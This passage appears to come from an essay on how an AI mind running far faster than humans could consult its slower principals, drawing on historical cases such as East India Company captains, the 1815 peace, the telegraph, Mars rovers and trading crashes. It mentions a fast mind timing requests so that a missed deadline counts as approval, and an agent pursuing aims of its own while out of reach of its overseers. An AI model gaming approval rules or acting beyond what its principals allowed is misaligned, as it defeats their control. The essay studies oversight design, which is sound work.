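The same formulas roughly estimate how much a fast mind loses by learning at human pace. Suppose it makes one decision per subjective hour, a bad decision loses at most a dollar, and it learns each result a calendar day later. At a speedup of 1,000, it makes 8.76 million decisions in a calendar year. In an adversarial setting it loses about $460,000, 32 times as much as a human-speed mind would lose over the same amount of work. In a stable setting it loses about $27,000. The theory leaves out constant factors, so only the comparison means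 much. Late correction is probably good enough for a client's taste in brick, but not for a negotiation with a clever rival.

All of this assumes that the learner can recover from its mistakes. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) examines the case where it can't. In the paper's model, every decision carries some chance of catastrophe, and the learner's overall chance of avoiding one is the product of its chances at each step. If each decision is 99.9% safe, the chance of surviving 1,000 of them is 37%. A mind that makes one such decision per subjective day would take 2.7 years to make 1,000 at human speed. At a speedup of 1,000, it would make them all in one calendar day, before its principals had answered the first question.

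The learner in the model can ask a mentor what to do, but only a limited number of times. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, it must either ask constantly or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's way of deciding is simple enough for a program to learn in ordinary conditions, the learner can be nearly as safe as the mentor while asking less and less often. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) describes the basic method, in which the learner acts on its own when a situation is close to one it has already asked about and asks otherwise.

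The mentor in this work answers immediately, but a fast mind using the same method would have to put off each unfamiliar and dangerous act for 2.7 subjective years. Most of those waits would come early in a new job, when almost everything is unfamiliar.

### Who sets the deadline?

Deadlines set by people or physical processes don't come sooner when the mind runs faster. If a client needs a set of plans in two months, waiting a day for an answer uses less than 2% of that time, however fast the mind runs. A deadline set by another fast process, such as a rival mind or an automated attack, may pass before a human has read the question.

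*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) illustrates the danger of rushed decisions by imagining the events of the last century at ten times their pace. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war, lasts 31 hours instead of thirteen days. President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to respond to the Soviet leader's ultimatum. Vasily Arkhipov, an officer on a Soviet submarine, has less than an hour to talk his captain out of launching a nuclear torpedo. The president's brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would probably have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". That is one participant's judgement, but it suggests the slow discussion improved the decision.

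The danger comes from technology speeding up while people stay slow. If everything sped up equally, history would take the same course and finish sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the mismatch to a century in which technology advanced as it actually did but everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

A fast mind that answers to slower humans is in the opposite position, because it speeds up while events continue at their usual pace. If a mind running at 1,000 times human speed had advised Kennedy during the real crisis, it would have had almost 36 subjective years to think. It could have asked him a question on the first day, waited until the second for his answer, and still had twelve days left. The wait would have been very long for the mind, but events would not have forced it to act sooner.

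That changes if both sides rely on fast minds. Thirteen days of moves and countermoves between minds running at 1,000 times human speed would take 19 minutes of clock time, slightly less time than Kennedy has to answer one ultimatum in the accelerated crisis. A mind that wanted human permission for each move could not get it in time. It could only try to slow the exchange or follow instructions its principals had given in advance.

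Some physical deadlines are also too short for a meeting. Sandberg notes that a missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Moscow and Washington, which is just long enough for the leaders to negotiate by telephone, but only five minutes between Islamabad and Delhi. In those five minutes, a mind running 1,000 times as fast as a human would have three and a half subjective days to think, while its principals would have almost no time to do so.

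People can sometimes remove a deadline that rivals have created, as in space settlement. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that probes at 99% of the speed of light would reach the nearest ten star systems in around a decade and most reachable galaxies in 30 billion years. On that scale it hardly matters whether humans take a day or a year to decide about a launch. The hurry comes from the possibility that whoever settles a star system first can keep it indefinitely. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an international agreement that nobody will send such probes without widespread approval, which would give everyone time to deliberate.

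### How much has to stop

The wording of a question can determine how much work has to wait for the answer. An architect who asks which of two plots the client prefers, instead of only whether to build on one of them, can design the rooms both houses would share while waiting. A mind choosing between two lines of research can likewise run the experiments that both require. At 1,000 times human speed, a one-day wait gives it 2.7 subjective years. It might learn enough in that time to tell its principals which line is better, though they would have to hear this before they answered.

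Asking about early decisions tends to hold up the most work, but if the mind guesses wrong, it may have to redo everything that depended on them. Suppose ten subjective years of work depend on a choice, and the mind has a 20% chance of choosing wrongly. It would lose two years on average to redoing the work, which is less than the 2.7 years it would wait for a one-day reply at a speedup of 1,000. With a 30% chance of error, it would lose three years on average, and asking would be worthwhile just for the time it saves the mind.

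### Information and permission

When the principals would supply only information, a good prediction can replace their answer. If a mind is 99% sure which of two designs a client prefers, and building the wrong one would waste $1 million, asking averts an expected loss of only $10,000.

A prediction is still not permission, and a surgeon who is certain that a patient would agree to an operation has to ask anyway.

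It makes more sense for the principals to choose which decisions they want to keep than for the rule to treat the violation of a right as a harm with a fixed price. The mind would leave those decisions out of its calculation, and the principals could give up any of them if the delays became too expensive. A fixed price would not protect the principals at every speed, because the cost of waiting grows as the mind gets faster. A $10 million price on ignoring them would be enough at a speedup of 1,000, where a one-day wait costs $1 million, but not at a speedup of a million, where it costs $1 billion. The mind would have more reason to ignore the same people merely because it ran on faster hardware.

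Emergencies are a limited exception. Doctors may treat unconscious patients without consent when a delay would endanger the patients' lives, because the patients can't answer in time and most people would want to be treated. A doctor couldn't skip consent just because waiting was burdensome.

### Six kinds of decision

The table applies these considerations to six kinds of decision. The entries are judgements about typical cases, assuming a mind that runs about 1,000 times faster than a human and principals who take a day to answer.

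| Decision | Can people undo it? | Usual source of the deadline | Work that stops | What the humans supply | What the mind should do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Founding rules and values | Rarely | Human politics | Most of it | The right to decide | Ask, even if everything stops |
| Irreversible release of a technology | No | Human plans, or a fast rival | Little, if tests can continue | Information and the right to decide | Ask before the release |
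| Large resource commitments | Partly, at a cost | Markets and suppliers | Whatever needs the resources | Mostly the right to decide | Ask above an agreed amount |
| Research direction | Yes, apart from lost time | The mind's own schedule | Some of it | Mostly information | Ask, and work on what the options share |
| Routine technical choices | Usually | The mind's own schedule | A little each time, but very often | Little it doesn't know | Decide, and report later |
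| Emergencies that end before a reply | Varies | A fast process or a physical event | Everything, if it waits | Nothing in time | Follow advance instructions and keep options open |

Founding rules justify the longest waits because the rules may last so long. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that the constitution of a world government, with no rival states and with AI to help preserve it, could remain in force for an extremely long time. Suppose the citizens of a country wanted a full year to debate a new constitution, and a mind running at 1,000 times human speed did nothing else until they finished. At $1,000 per subjective day, its lost work would be worth $365 million, or a little over a dollar per person in a country with the population of the United States.

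Resource commitments are harder to classify, because the money may or may not be recoverable. The OECD notes that some equipment has only one use, citing investment in fishing fleets as an example. A mind that rents computers for a week can stop renting them, but if it orders a fleet that nobody else wants, its principals may be unable to get the money back. The spending limit above which it has to ask should therefore be lower for specialised equipment than for things it can easily resell.

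The mind should normally make routine technical choices itself, since asking thousands of trivial questions would delay the important ones. But it isn't always obvious which choices are routine. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that early decisions about technical protocols still shape the internet. Many of those decisions must have looked like ordinary engineering at the time. When a mind can't tell whether a choice will be easy to change later, it could ask its principals about the whole class of such choices, because one answer might settle hundreds of later cases.

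Sandberg suggests that when there is too little time for careful thought, people can still use "cached" actions they planned beforehand. Stock exchanges already do something like this with automatic trading halts. If no plan fits, the mind should choose whichever effective action is easiest to reverse. For example, a mind that detects a gas leak can close a valve, which someone can reopen, and leave the decision about demolishing the building until the humans have replied.

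### When waiting is dangerous

The rule counts only the work the mind loses by waiting and ignores any danger in the world during the wait. Sandberg argues that waiting in a dangerous situation can be worse than taking a risk to leave it. Following Bostrom, he distinguishes a *state risk*, which lasts as long as the world stays in a dangerous condition, from a *transition risk*, which comes from trying to leave that condition. The possibility of nuclear war is a state risk. A radical disarmament deal might end it, but the deal could go wrong and briefly make war more likely. Acting sooner reduces the state risk but leaves less time to prepare, which increases the transition risk. A mind with a good plan for ending a danger may therefore do harm by waiting for permission to carry it out.

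The harm from a one-day wait depends on how fast the danger accumulates. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, weighs that danger against the benefit of waiting to launch a superintelligent system that could protect humanity from other threats. Waiting is best as long as the yearly percentage growth in the chance of a safe launch exceeds the yearly background risk. Suppose the background risk of extinction is 0.1% a year and the risk from the launch falls by a tenth of its current value each year. It is then best to launch once the launch risk has fallen to about 1%.

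If the background risk of disaster is 0.1% a year, waiting one extra day carries a risk of about one in 365,000. A one-day meeting is worthwhile if it improves the chance of success by more than that, which is very easy to do. In an acute crisis with a 5% chance of disaster each day, the meeting would have to improve the chance of success by about 5%, and many meetings would not.

The mind's speed doesn't directly affect this calculation. State risk accumulates in calendar time, so a one-day wait exposes the world to one day of danger, whether the mind experiences it as one day or a thousand. After a thousand subjective days, the mind might be impatient enough to think otherwise. Its speed does matter indirectly, because other minds may be just as fast, and the dangers they create could grow much more quickly than nuclear or natural ones.

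The principals may also disagree about how much danger is acceptable. In the same model, a government that feared for its own survival and estimated the background risk at 1% a year would accept a launch risk of about 9%. A mind that consulted only that government would get permission much earlier than one that consulted everyone the launch might kill.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that people often underestimate the harm done by delay. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who has to decide when to have a risky operation. About 170,000 people die every day, and a safe superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths. Suppose it would prevent all of them from the day of its launch, and that a failed launch would kill everyone. Delaying the launch by a day for a meeting would then lead to about 170,000 deaths. With about 8.2 billion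 people alive, the meeting would save more lives than the delay took if it reduced the chance of failure by more than about one in 48,000.

A delay for a single meeting is still fairly easy to justify, but a committee that kept asking for another day would eventually delay too long. In Bostrom's model, an early launch is best when safety is improving either very quickly, because a short delay is enough, or very slowly, because a delay achieves little. The longest delays make sense in between. Under many assumptions, he recommends moving quickly to the necessary capability, then pausing briefly before full deployment. A fast mind could do much the same by preparing at full speed and consulting the humans it answers to before the final, irreversible step. His analysis counts only the interests of people already alive. If future generations count as well, even a very small reduction in the risk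 of extinction could justify a long delay.

People also disagree about how large the state risks are. Bostrom considered the risks of remaining in the present situation low compared with the risk from AI, according to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to his earlier book. The guide also records an objection based on the "Great Filter", the idea that something stops most civilisations before they spread through space. If the filter is an ordinary danger nobody has recognised, waiting is riskier than it looks.

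Waiting can also have irreversible effects. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a bargain that the United States and China could make before either knew which of them would build superintelligence first. Both might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's future power and resources to a 20% chance of having everything. Once one of them had won, it would no longer have a reason to share. A fast mind that saw the chance of such a bargain would have to consult its principals while the outcome was still uncertain. They could take a day or even a week to answer if the uncertainty was likely to last months, but if it was likely to last an hour, they would have to decide what they wanted before the chance arose.

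## What happened when people and machines could not ask in time?

No human has worked for principals a thousand times slower than themselves, but many have waited months for an answer. An official in Calcutta who waited a year for a reply from London was in roughly the same position as a mind running at 365 times human speed whose principals take a day to answer. Astronauts on Mars, who might wait 40 minutes for a radio signal to reach Earth and return, would be in the position of a mind running at 40 times human speed whose principals take a minute. The table converts other delays by dividing each by the speedup.

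| Delay | Length | Equivalent delay at a speedup of 100 | Equivalent delay at 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Letter from India to London, and the reply | About a year | 3.7 days | 8.8 hours |
| News of peace from Europe to New York, 1815 | 7 weeks | 12 hours | 71 minutes |
| Question and answer across the Atlantic by steamship | 20 days | 4.8 hours | 29 minutes |
| The same by telegraph, 1866 | 2.6 days | 38 minutes | 4 minutes |
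| Signal to Mars and back | 40 minutes | 24 seconds | 2.4 seconds |
| Artificial delay on the space station, both ways | 100 seconds | 1 second | 0.1 seconds |

For a mind running at 1,000 times human speed, waiting a day for a committee's answer is like a human waiting 1,000 days, nearly three times as long as people in Calcutta waited for a reply from London.

### Governing India by letter

The English East India Company, a trading firm that received a royal monopoly in 1600 and later ruled much of India, depended on letters carried by ship. Around 1801, a letter from India took four to six months to reach England, and the reply took at least as long, according to McGill Library's *The Letters*. The Gwillim Project's *Reading the Letters*, which uses the same family's correspondence, gives about six months each way. Some letters never arrived because the ship sank or an enemy captured it,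 and the writer might not suspect the loss for a year. In 1800 the Governor-General, Marquis Wellesley, complained that he had gone nearly seven months without hearing from England.

The directors in London tried to keep control by writing a great deal. The philosopher John Stuart Mill spent 35 years in the office that drafted their despatches, and the introduction to his *Writings on India* (1990) describes the procedure. Twenty-four directors met about twice a week. A government body, the Board of Control, had to approve every draft and could change it. Until 1804 a single official, the Examiner, drafted nearly all the correspondence himself. The Board could send secret instructions on war, peace and diplomacy through a committee of only three directors, but everything else went through the full procedure before it reached a ship.

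Few of these despatches could have arrived in time to settle an urgent question. But they could still set principles for later cases, and the office intended them partly as general guidance for the governments in Calcutta, Bombay and Madras. The humans a fast-running mind answers to could likewise use their late answers to guide its later decisions.

Sandberg suggests that an empire can't hold a distant province if the province can raise an army before the capital hears of the rebellion and its troops arrive. The usual solution is to give local governors the power to respond. If a province needed two years to prepare, and news and troops each took six months to travel, London had about a year to decide and mobilise. A mind running at 1,000 times human speed lives through two years in 17.5 hours, so the humans it answers to would have to notice a rebellion, agree on a response and carry it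 out in that time.

A local governor responds faster, but he may have aims of his own. Wellesley fought wars of conquest that the East India Company's directors considered far too expensive, and they could object only after he had begun or finished a campaign. He went home in 1805 under pressure from them, and the Company kept most of the territory.

### Captains who stayed too long

The Company's ship captains disobeyed on a smaller scale but much more often, and they left better records. In *Malfeasance and the Foundations for Global Trade*, Erikson and Bearman (2006) reconstructed the routes of more than 4,500 voyages between 1601 and 1833 from logs, ledgers and letters. Captains were supposed to carry silver and goods to a Company warehouse in Asia, load the waiting cargo and sail home after about six months in the region. Many instead traded between Asian ports for their own profit.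 They were six to eight months from any central authority, and years could pass before the directors punished anyone.

The Company had partly created this temptation. By 1680 it had given up its own trade between Asian ports and left it to individuals. It also let officers carry private goods in its ships, partly to keep them content on low pay. A captain who stayed an extra season could therefore trade for himself on a ship the Company was paying for. The Company leased its ships and owed the owners a fee for every late return. These fees may have taken up as much as 36% of the profits in some seasons.

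The directors made officers swear oaths and sign bonds that required them to forfeit money if they broke the rules. Neither did much good, perhaps partly because punishment came so late. Between 15% and 20% of the Company's men died in each sailing season, so if a penalty took three seasons to arrive, about 40 to 50% of the men who had earned it would already be dead.

No captain recorded his own disobedience in the Company's books, so Erikson and Bearman had to infer it. They classed a voyage as private trade if it spent longer in Asia than the average for its season and returned to a port it had already visited. They excluded trips back and forth between only two ports, because the Company sometimes hired out its ships for those. By this test, 288 of 1,070 voyages (27%) between 1680 and 1764 were private trade. Some of these may have been innocent voyages with bad luck, but trading alone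 in unfamiliar ports took local knowledge, and captains who had already sailed in four or more of the regions on their route made private voyages 66% of the time, compared with 26% for captains who knew none of them. Bad luck is unlikely to explain that pattern, since inexperienced captains were more likely to miss the season by accident.

These voyages changed Asian trade. When Erikson and Bearman removed them from the map of routes for 1712, 1720 and 1728, the Company's network broke into two unconnected parts. Removing the same number of ordinary voyages to the same destinations did less damage in every period. Private traders were also twice as likely as other captains to find new ports. The Company ended up with better information about prices and more places to buy, and by the 1760s it was the leading commercial power in the region.

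The directors hadn't planned any of this. Their letters kept urging captains to hurry, and they offered bonuses for punctuality. Their Dutch rivals instead governed from Batavia, now Jakarta, which was much nearer to their agents than Amsterdam. According to Erikson and Bearman, the officials there protected the income they already had, and the Dutch failed to open direct trade with China. Superiors who are closer answer sooner, but they can also stop agents from trying things that nobody at headquarters has thought of.

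These cases don't show that principals should welcome disobedience from an agent they can't reach. The captains and the Company both wanted to make money by trading, so the time the captains stole from the Company still went into building trade. Wellesley's wars, by contrast, cost the Company a fortune. Judging either case by the Company's success also leaves out the people it came to rule, whom nobody consulted.

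By contrast, Hejeebu (2005) argues in *Contract Enforcement in the English East India Company* that private trade, together with the threat of dismissal, made the Company's contracts work. She agrees that bonds served little purpose and says the same of salaries. Presumably a servant growing rich from his position had much more to lose than one who lived on his wages. The two studies can both be right, because Hejeebu explains why the Company's servants did their jobs at all, and a captain could load the Company's cargo faithfully and still bring it home a year late.

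The Company regained control of its captains in the late eighteenth century, well before it had steamships or a telegraph. Until the 1780s, the owner of a leased ship could sell the post of captain, and buyers could pass it on to their heirs, so the Company had little say over who commanded its voyages. Private voyages declined after the directors reformed this system and conquest gave them more power in the region, even though London was still half a year away. Competition from other traders had also made private voyages less profitable. The distance from London had made disobedience hard to punish, but much of the problem was that the Company could neither choose its captains nor easily replace them.

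### A battle after the peace

On 8 January 1815, British troops attacked an American army outside New Orleans and lost about 2,000 men, killed, wounded or captured. British and American negotiators had signed a peace treaty at Ghent, in present-day Belgium, fifteen days earlier, but the news did not reach New York until 11 February. For a mind running at 1,000 times human speed, the equivalent would be that the people it answers to settle a dispute, take 71 minutes to tell it, and find that it fought a battle 22 minutes after the settlement.

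Faster news would probably have saved those men, but the commanders weren't breaking the treaty, which took effect only when both governments had ratified it. The United States did so in mid-February. The negotiators knew that their captains and generals would keep fighting until the news reached them, so they wrote rules for captures at sea. These would remain lawful for 12 days after ratification off most of the North American coast, for longer periods farther away, and for 120 days in the most distant waters. Captors had to return any ship they took after the limit for that area.

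One American captain, Lewis Warrington, was still fighting after even this generous schedule had run out. On 30 June 1815, in the strait between Java and Sumatra, his sloop *Peacock* met the *Nautilus*, a small armed ship belonging to the East India Company. The British commander called across that the war was over. Warrington suspected a trick, demanded that he lower his flag, and opened fire when the commander refused, killing several of the *Nautilus*'s crew. Warrington gave the ship back once he was satisfied that the peace was real.

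He had received the right answer, but from an enemy, and had no quick way to check it. A fast mind could easily face the same difficulty. If it receives a message that its principals have changed their minds, confirming this with a human may take another full wait, and carrying on in the meantime may do irreversible harm. Principals can spare it this wait by agreeing in advance on how it will recognise a real order. They can also specify, as the negotiators at Ghent did, when a new rule takes effect for a mind that has not heard of it, and who has to put things right if it acts on the old one.

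### When the news began to arrive in a day

The best measurement of what a shorter delay is worth comes from the cotton trade. Merchants bought cotton in New York, shipped it to Liverpool and sold it to British mills. They had to guess what the mills would pay when the cargo arrived, and before 1866 their latest news from Liverpool came by steamship. LSE Business Review's *The trade impact of the transatlantic telegraph* (2018) describes a jump in British demand in the autumn of 1865. New York prices rose only after a ship brought the news on 9 October, and merchants then shipped an unusually large quantity.

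A telegraph cable across the Atlantic began to work on 28 July 1866. It was the engineers' fifth attempt in almost ten years, so merchants could hardly have planned around the date. Steinwender (2018), in *Real Effects of Information Frictions*, used this surprise as an experiment. She used newspapers in both cities to collect prices for the same grade of cotton, the amounts shipped and the age of the latest foreign news on each of 604 working days, from a year before the cable to a year after it.

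| | Year before the cable | Year after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average age of news from Liverpool | 10 days | 1.3 days |
| Average price gap between the cities, per pound | 2.56 pence | 1.65 pence |
| Average daily exports to Liverpool | 460 bales | 632 bales |

The average gap between the two prices fell by 35%, and its variance, a measure of how much it fluctuated, fell by 93%. Cotton was cheaper in the year after the cable, so the average gap fell only from 16% to 14% as a share of the New York price. Steinwender prefers to compare the gaps in pence because most of the cost of shipping cotton depended on its weight, not its price. The drop in variance is more convincing than the drop in the average because it is about as large whether or not one adjusts for cheaper cotton.

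Steinwender's data begin only three months after the American Civil War ended, so the first year might have been erratic for reasons unrelated to news. To rule this out, she also looked within each year. Bad weather sometimes delayed the steamships, and the cable sometimes broke for a few days. In both periods the price gap varied more when the news was older.

She estimates that the telegraph was worth about 8% of the value of the cotton exported. About three-quarters of this gain came from sending cotton in the weeks when the mills needed it most, and the rest from a larger trade. The gain was a lot of money for one cable, but a modest share of the trade given that the delay had fallen by 87%. Merchants had coped fairly well with old news by allowing for the age of the last Liverpool price when they decided how much to ship. Warehouses also helped, since mills could draw on stored cotton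 while they waited for more.

A fast mind that needs facts about the human world should do better than these merchants, because much less happens while it waits. If a mind running at 1,000 times human speed waits ten subjective days, the cotton market has moved for only 14 minutes, rather than the ten days it had during a ten-day voyage. The price will usually have changed little.

Before the telegraph, an ambassador whose instructions were several weeks old had to use his own judgement, and sometimes committed his government to terms it hadn't seen. Once ministers could telegraph every day, they took back many of these decisions. The British diplomat Horace Rumbold complained that men who used to act for themselves were now content to sit at the end of the wire.

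Cutting the wait for each answer by 87% cuts the consultation burden by as much only if the number of questions stays the same. If principals who answer faster also expect to be consulted on almost eight times as many decisions, the mind waits as long in total as before. The principals may well prefer this, because they get more control for the same delay.

Slow news may have prevented a war. In November 1861 an American warship stopped the British mail steamer *Trent* and seized two Confederate envoys. No Atlantic cable was working, so the news took 19 days to reach London. By the time Britain's demand for the envoys' release arrived in Washington, tempers there had cooled somewhat, and the American government gave them up. People have argued ever since that a telegraph would have led to an angrier exchange, though nobody can test that. A mind running 1,000 times faster than humans could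 not count on the same benefit, because 19 days of its time would give the humans only 27 minutes to calm down.

### Waiting for Earth

The only experiments in which researchers deliberately delayed a working team's messages come from spaceflight. Kintz and colleagues reported one from the International Space Station in 2016. During a 166-day mission, three astronauts and 18 people on the ground did some tasks with normal communication and others with a 50-second delay in each direction. Participants reported worse communication, lower well-being and more frustration with the delay. In interviews, the astronauts said the delay caused the most trouble in tasks that required a lot of talk with the ground and in tasks that gave the crew little freedom to make their own decisions.

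Only three astronauts took part, and the participants rated their own performance. The delay was also tiny for a fast mind, since one running 100 times faster than a human would wait that long even if a human read its question, thought and replied within one second. If trained professionals find such a delay frustrating, a fast mind would probably need to plan its work from the start so that it rarely talked to humans in the middle of a task.

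A signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars, depending on where the planets are, so engineers can't steer a rover there with a joystick. They usually send it a list of commands for the day. The rover carries them out, with some freedom to pick its own path around rocks, and sends back pictures and measurements that the engineers use to plan the next day. If something goes seriously wrong, the rover stops and waits for instructions.

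The method works because a rover does so little that a team can plan each day's work the day before. A mind running at 1,000 times human speed would do 2.7 years of work in a day, and no team could write step-by-step instructions for all of it. People could give it only goals and limits, so it would have to make most of the decisions that engineers make for a rover.

Stopping also suits a rover exploring Mars, since a rock it fails to examine today will almost certainly be there tomorrow, but it doesn't suit a landing. When the rover *Curiosity* arrived in August 2012, its descent through the atmosphere took seven minutes and its signals took 14 minutes to reach Earth. By the time the engineers learned that the descent had started, the rover had already been on the ground, intact or not, for seven minutes. They had therefore made every decision beforehand, and the spacecraft had to choose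 among their prepared responses by itself. They could prepare these responses because they knew nearly everything that a landing involves and had years to rehearse it, whereas a mind that meets a new kind of emergency has no prepared responses to choose from.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

On stock exchanges, people are close at hand, but events move too fast for them. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by about 5% within minutes, then regained most of the loss almost as fast. In a joint report that September, the two American market regulators traced the fall to a day of nervous trading and one very large order. An investment firm was using a program to sell 75,000 contracts on the future level of a share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of recent trading volume, regardless of price or time. Other programs bought the contracts and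 quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the first program sell faster.

At 2:45 and 28 seconds, an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to rise.

Five seconds is too short even for a phone call. The halt seems to have helped without any human answer, by interrupting programs that were reacting to one another and giving buyers time to come forward. A single crash can't prove that prices would have kept falling without the halt. But if the regulators' account is right, a fast process may sometimes need only a pause, which is much easier to provide than a decision. For a mind running 1,000 times faster than a human, a five-second pause lasts 83 minutes, long enough to check its own work even if no human has noticed anything.

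The halt covered only the futures contract. Shares in individual companies kept falling for several minutes because many automated traders had withdrawn from the market. Some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000. The fall was too small to trigger the rule for halting the whole stock market.

Sandberg warns about this weakness. An automatic halt stops the events that its designers described in advance but may let anything else through, which creates a false sense of security. It needs a signal that appears whenever there is trouble and at no other time. Otherwise, it will interrupt harmless activity or miss some kinds of trouble. Price and volume are sensible measures, but he notes that they may not reveal a subtle change in how different shares move together, even when that change is the first sign of a wider crisis.

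### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

After the 2010 crash, regulators introduced trading halts for individual shares, generally triggered by a price change of 10% or more within five minutes. On 1 August 2012, a software failure at Knight Capital, one of the largest share traders in the United States, mostly did not trigger them. Knight had installed new software on seven of its eight order-handling servers but missed the eighth. When the market opened, that server ran an old, disused function that kept sending orders without accounting for those already filled. In 45 minutes, Knight made more than four million trades in 154 shares while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

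According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against Knight, only 37 of the 154 stocks moved by more than 10%. The market's trading halts depended on price changes, but Knight's problem was mainly the quantity it was buying and selling. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but no automatic control enforced it.

Nothing delayed communication at Knight. The staff were in the office and could see that something was wrong, but they spent most of the 45 minutes working out what it was. They first tried to fix it by removing the new software from the seven servers where it was working properly, which made those servers fail the same way the eighth had. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had also sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. Nobody acted on them, because the firm did not use those messages as alerts.

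So even if the humans had answered at once, it would have made little difference until they understood the question. A mind running 1,000 times faster than humans does about a month of work in 45 minutes, and it may be making the same mistake the whole time. Its principals should probably assume that they will need at least as long as Knight's engineers did, and that their first instruction may be wrong. A limit on total losses, if connected, would stop the mind automatically and protect them during that time, whatever the cause of the mistake.

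### How well do the old cases fit?

Asking by ship differs from asking as a fast mind mainly in what goes out of date during the wait. A year passed in both London and Calcutta while a letter made the round trip, so the official in Calcutta received advice about a war or a harvest that was long over. If a mind running at 365 times human speed waits a subjective year, its answer arrives the next day, when the human world has barely changed. But the answer takes no account of what the mind has done or learned since it asked. So the cotton merchants' method of estimating what had changed at the other end is more useful to the principals than to the mind.

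The Company's directors also felt the delay. They waited as long for news as their captains waited for orders, and late ships cost them money, so they had good reason to look for remedies. A committee that answers a fast-running mind in a day would have to make a deliberate effort to feel similar impatience, such as recording how many subjective years the mind waits for each answer.

A fast-running agent may also change faster than the people it answers to. A captain left home for two or three years and returned to the same country and employer, still sharing their language and most of their habits. A mind running at 1,000 times human speed would experience 233 years, the entire span of the Company's voyages, in about 85 calendar days. An emulation might start with as much in common with its principals as any captain had, but it would have to maintain that for as long as it took English trade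 in Asia to grow from a few ships to an empire. None of the cases shows whether a single mind could do so, because no one has ever lived that long.

Rovers and trading programs had no interests of their own, so they are a poor guide to anything that involves motives. They failed because people had given them bad instructions or hadn't foreseen something. A fast mind could fail in those ways too, but it could also want something its principals don't. The captains are a better comparison for that danger, though even they were slow enough for the directors to study a voyage and choose a different captain for the next one.

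Replacing a bad agent is perhaps the hardest of the Company's remedies to apply to a fast-running mind. If an inquiry into its conduct takes a calendar month, a mind running at 1,000 times human speed lives through 82 years before it hears the result. The threat of dismissal would deter it only if it cared about something so far off, and by the time it was dismissed it might have little in common with the mind that misbehaved. The principals could pause it during the inquiry, which the directors could never do to a captain at sea. Pausing would prevent further damage and keep the mind from changing before they judged it.

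## What can shorten the wait or stand in for the meeting?

The principals of a fast mind can often shorten the wait for an answer. The East India Company's directors couldn't shorten the distance between London and Calcutta, so they changed how they chose their captains. In the running example, a mind at 1,000 times human speed needs twelve one-day answers per subjective year, which reduces its effective speedup to 29.5. That figure depends on how long each answer takes, how many questions the mind asks, and how much of its work stops while it waits. Halving any one of these would raise the effective speedup to about 57. Halving all three would raise it to almost 200, so modest changes are worth combining.

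### Getting an answer sooner

If the committee were on call day and night and the mind drafted the reply letters in advance, the one-day meeting would shrink to 9.5 hours, and the twelve-question job would take 5.1 days instead of 12.4. An official with the power to decide alone might answer within an hour, which would cut the job to 21 hours and raise the effective speedup to 422. Keeping such an official on duty for all 168 hours of the week would take at least five people working ordinary hours.

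Most of the official's advantage comes from skipping the discussion, and a tired official at three in the morning may approve something the full committee would have refused. The principals could limit the damage by letting the official refuse or postpone anything, but approve only what the committee can reverse the next day.

A rule could also make the committee answer faster, and Sandberg mentions that governments can mandate limits on response times. Such a rule has to establish whether a missed deadline counts as approval or refusal. If it counts as approval, a mind that wants a yes has a reason to ask when the committee is unlikely to answer in time, such as late on a Friday. Counting it as refusal lets a busy committee block good work it has never read. Refusal is still the safer default because the mind can ask again, though with an eight-hour limit each new attempt may take another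 333 subjective days.

The mind can also spend a lot of its own time making a question easy to answer. According to a discussion in the newsletter Understanding AI, people often give better and more detailed feedback once they see a concrete proposal. A chief executive who sees the blueprint for a factory may notice that she forgot something. At a speedup of 1,000, a subjective month of drawing takes 44 minutes, so a fast architect could show the committee two finished designs instead of asking whether it prefers brick or stone. The committee might then decide in an hour instead of a day. But the architect would have chosen the two designs, and the committee might never hear of a third that it would have preferred.

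At the same meeting, the committee can decide some questions before they arise, for instance that the architect should use timber if the ground turns out to be soft. If it settles half of the twelve questions this way, the mind waits six days instead of twelve. However, the members spend time on cases that never happen. If each foreseen case has a one-in-four chance of arising, they make four decisions for every one the mind uses. Those decisions will probably also be worse, because the members have no finished drawing to react to.

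### Asking less often

The mind could save up its questions and send three at a time. Four one-day meetings would replace twelve, and the job would take 4.4 days. This works only if the committee can settle three questions in a day, discussing each for less than three hours. The mind would also have to plan three subjective months ahead, and the principals would see its work less often. Moving from monthly to quarterly checks would raise the average time an error goes unnoticed from half a subjective month to a month and a half.

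Principals can remove some questions by giving the mind *standing authority*, which is permission to decide a stated class of questions without asking. For example, a client might let an architect choose any fitting below a certain price. If nine of the twelve questions fall into such classes, the mind waits for only three answers and finishes in 3.4 days.

*Integrating AI Agents into Companies* recommends a similar change for businesses, from reviews to "standardized pre-approvals and surveillance", because waiting for several teams to review something is slow. It also says companies like reviews because a simple review catches the obvious problems, while a full list of requirements takes a long time to write and is often wrong. A fast mind could write the list in seconds, but its principals would still have to notice what was missing.

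The humans also have to decide which questions to keep for themselves. One view in the discussion at Understanding AI is that AI systems will increasingly make tactical decisions, as self-driving taxis already do every second, while generals keep strategic ones, such as what kinds of target to attack. A reader objected that this assumes a limit to AI's intelligence. The objection is fair if generals keep these decisions only because they make them better, but it is weaker if they keep them because they are accountable for the war, since they would still be accountable however intelligent AI became.

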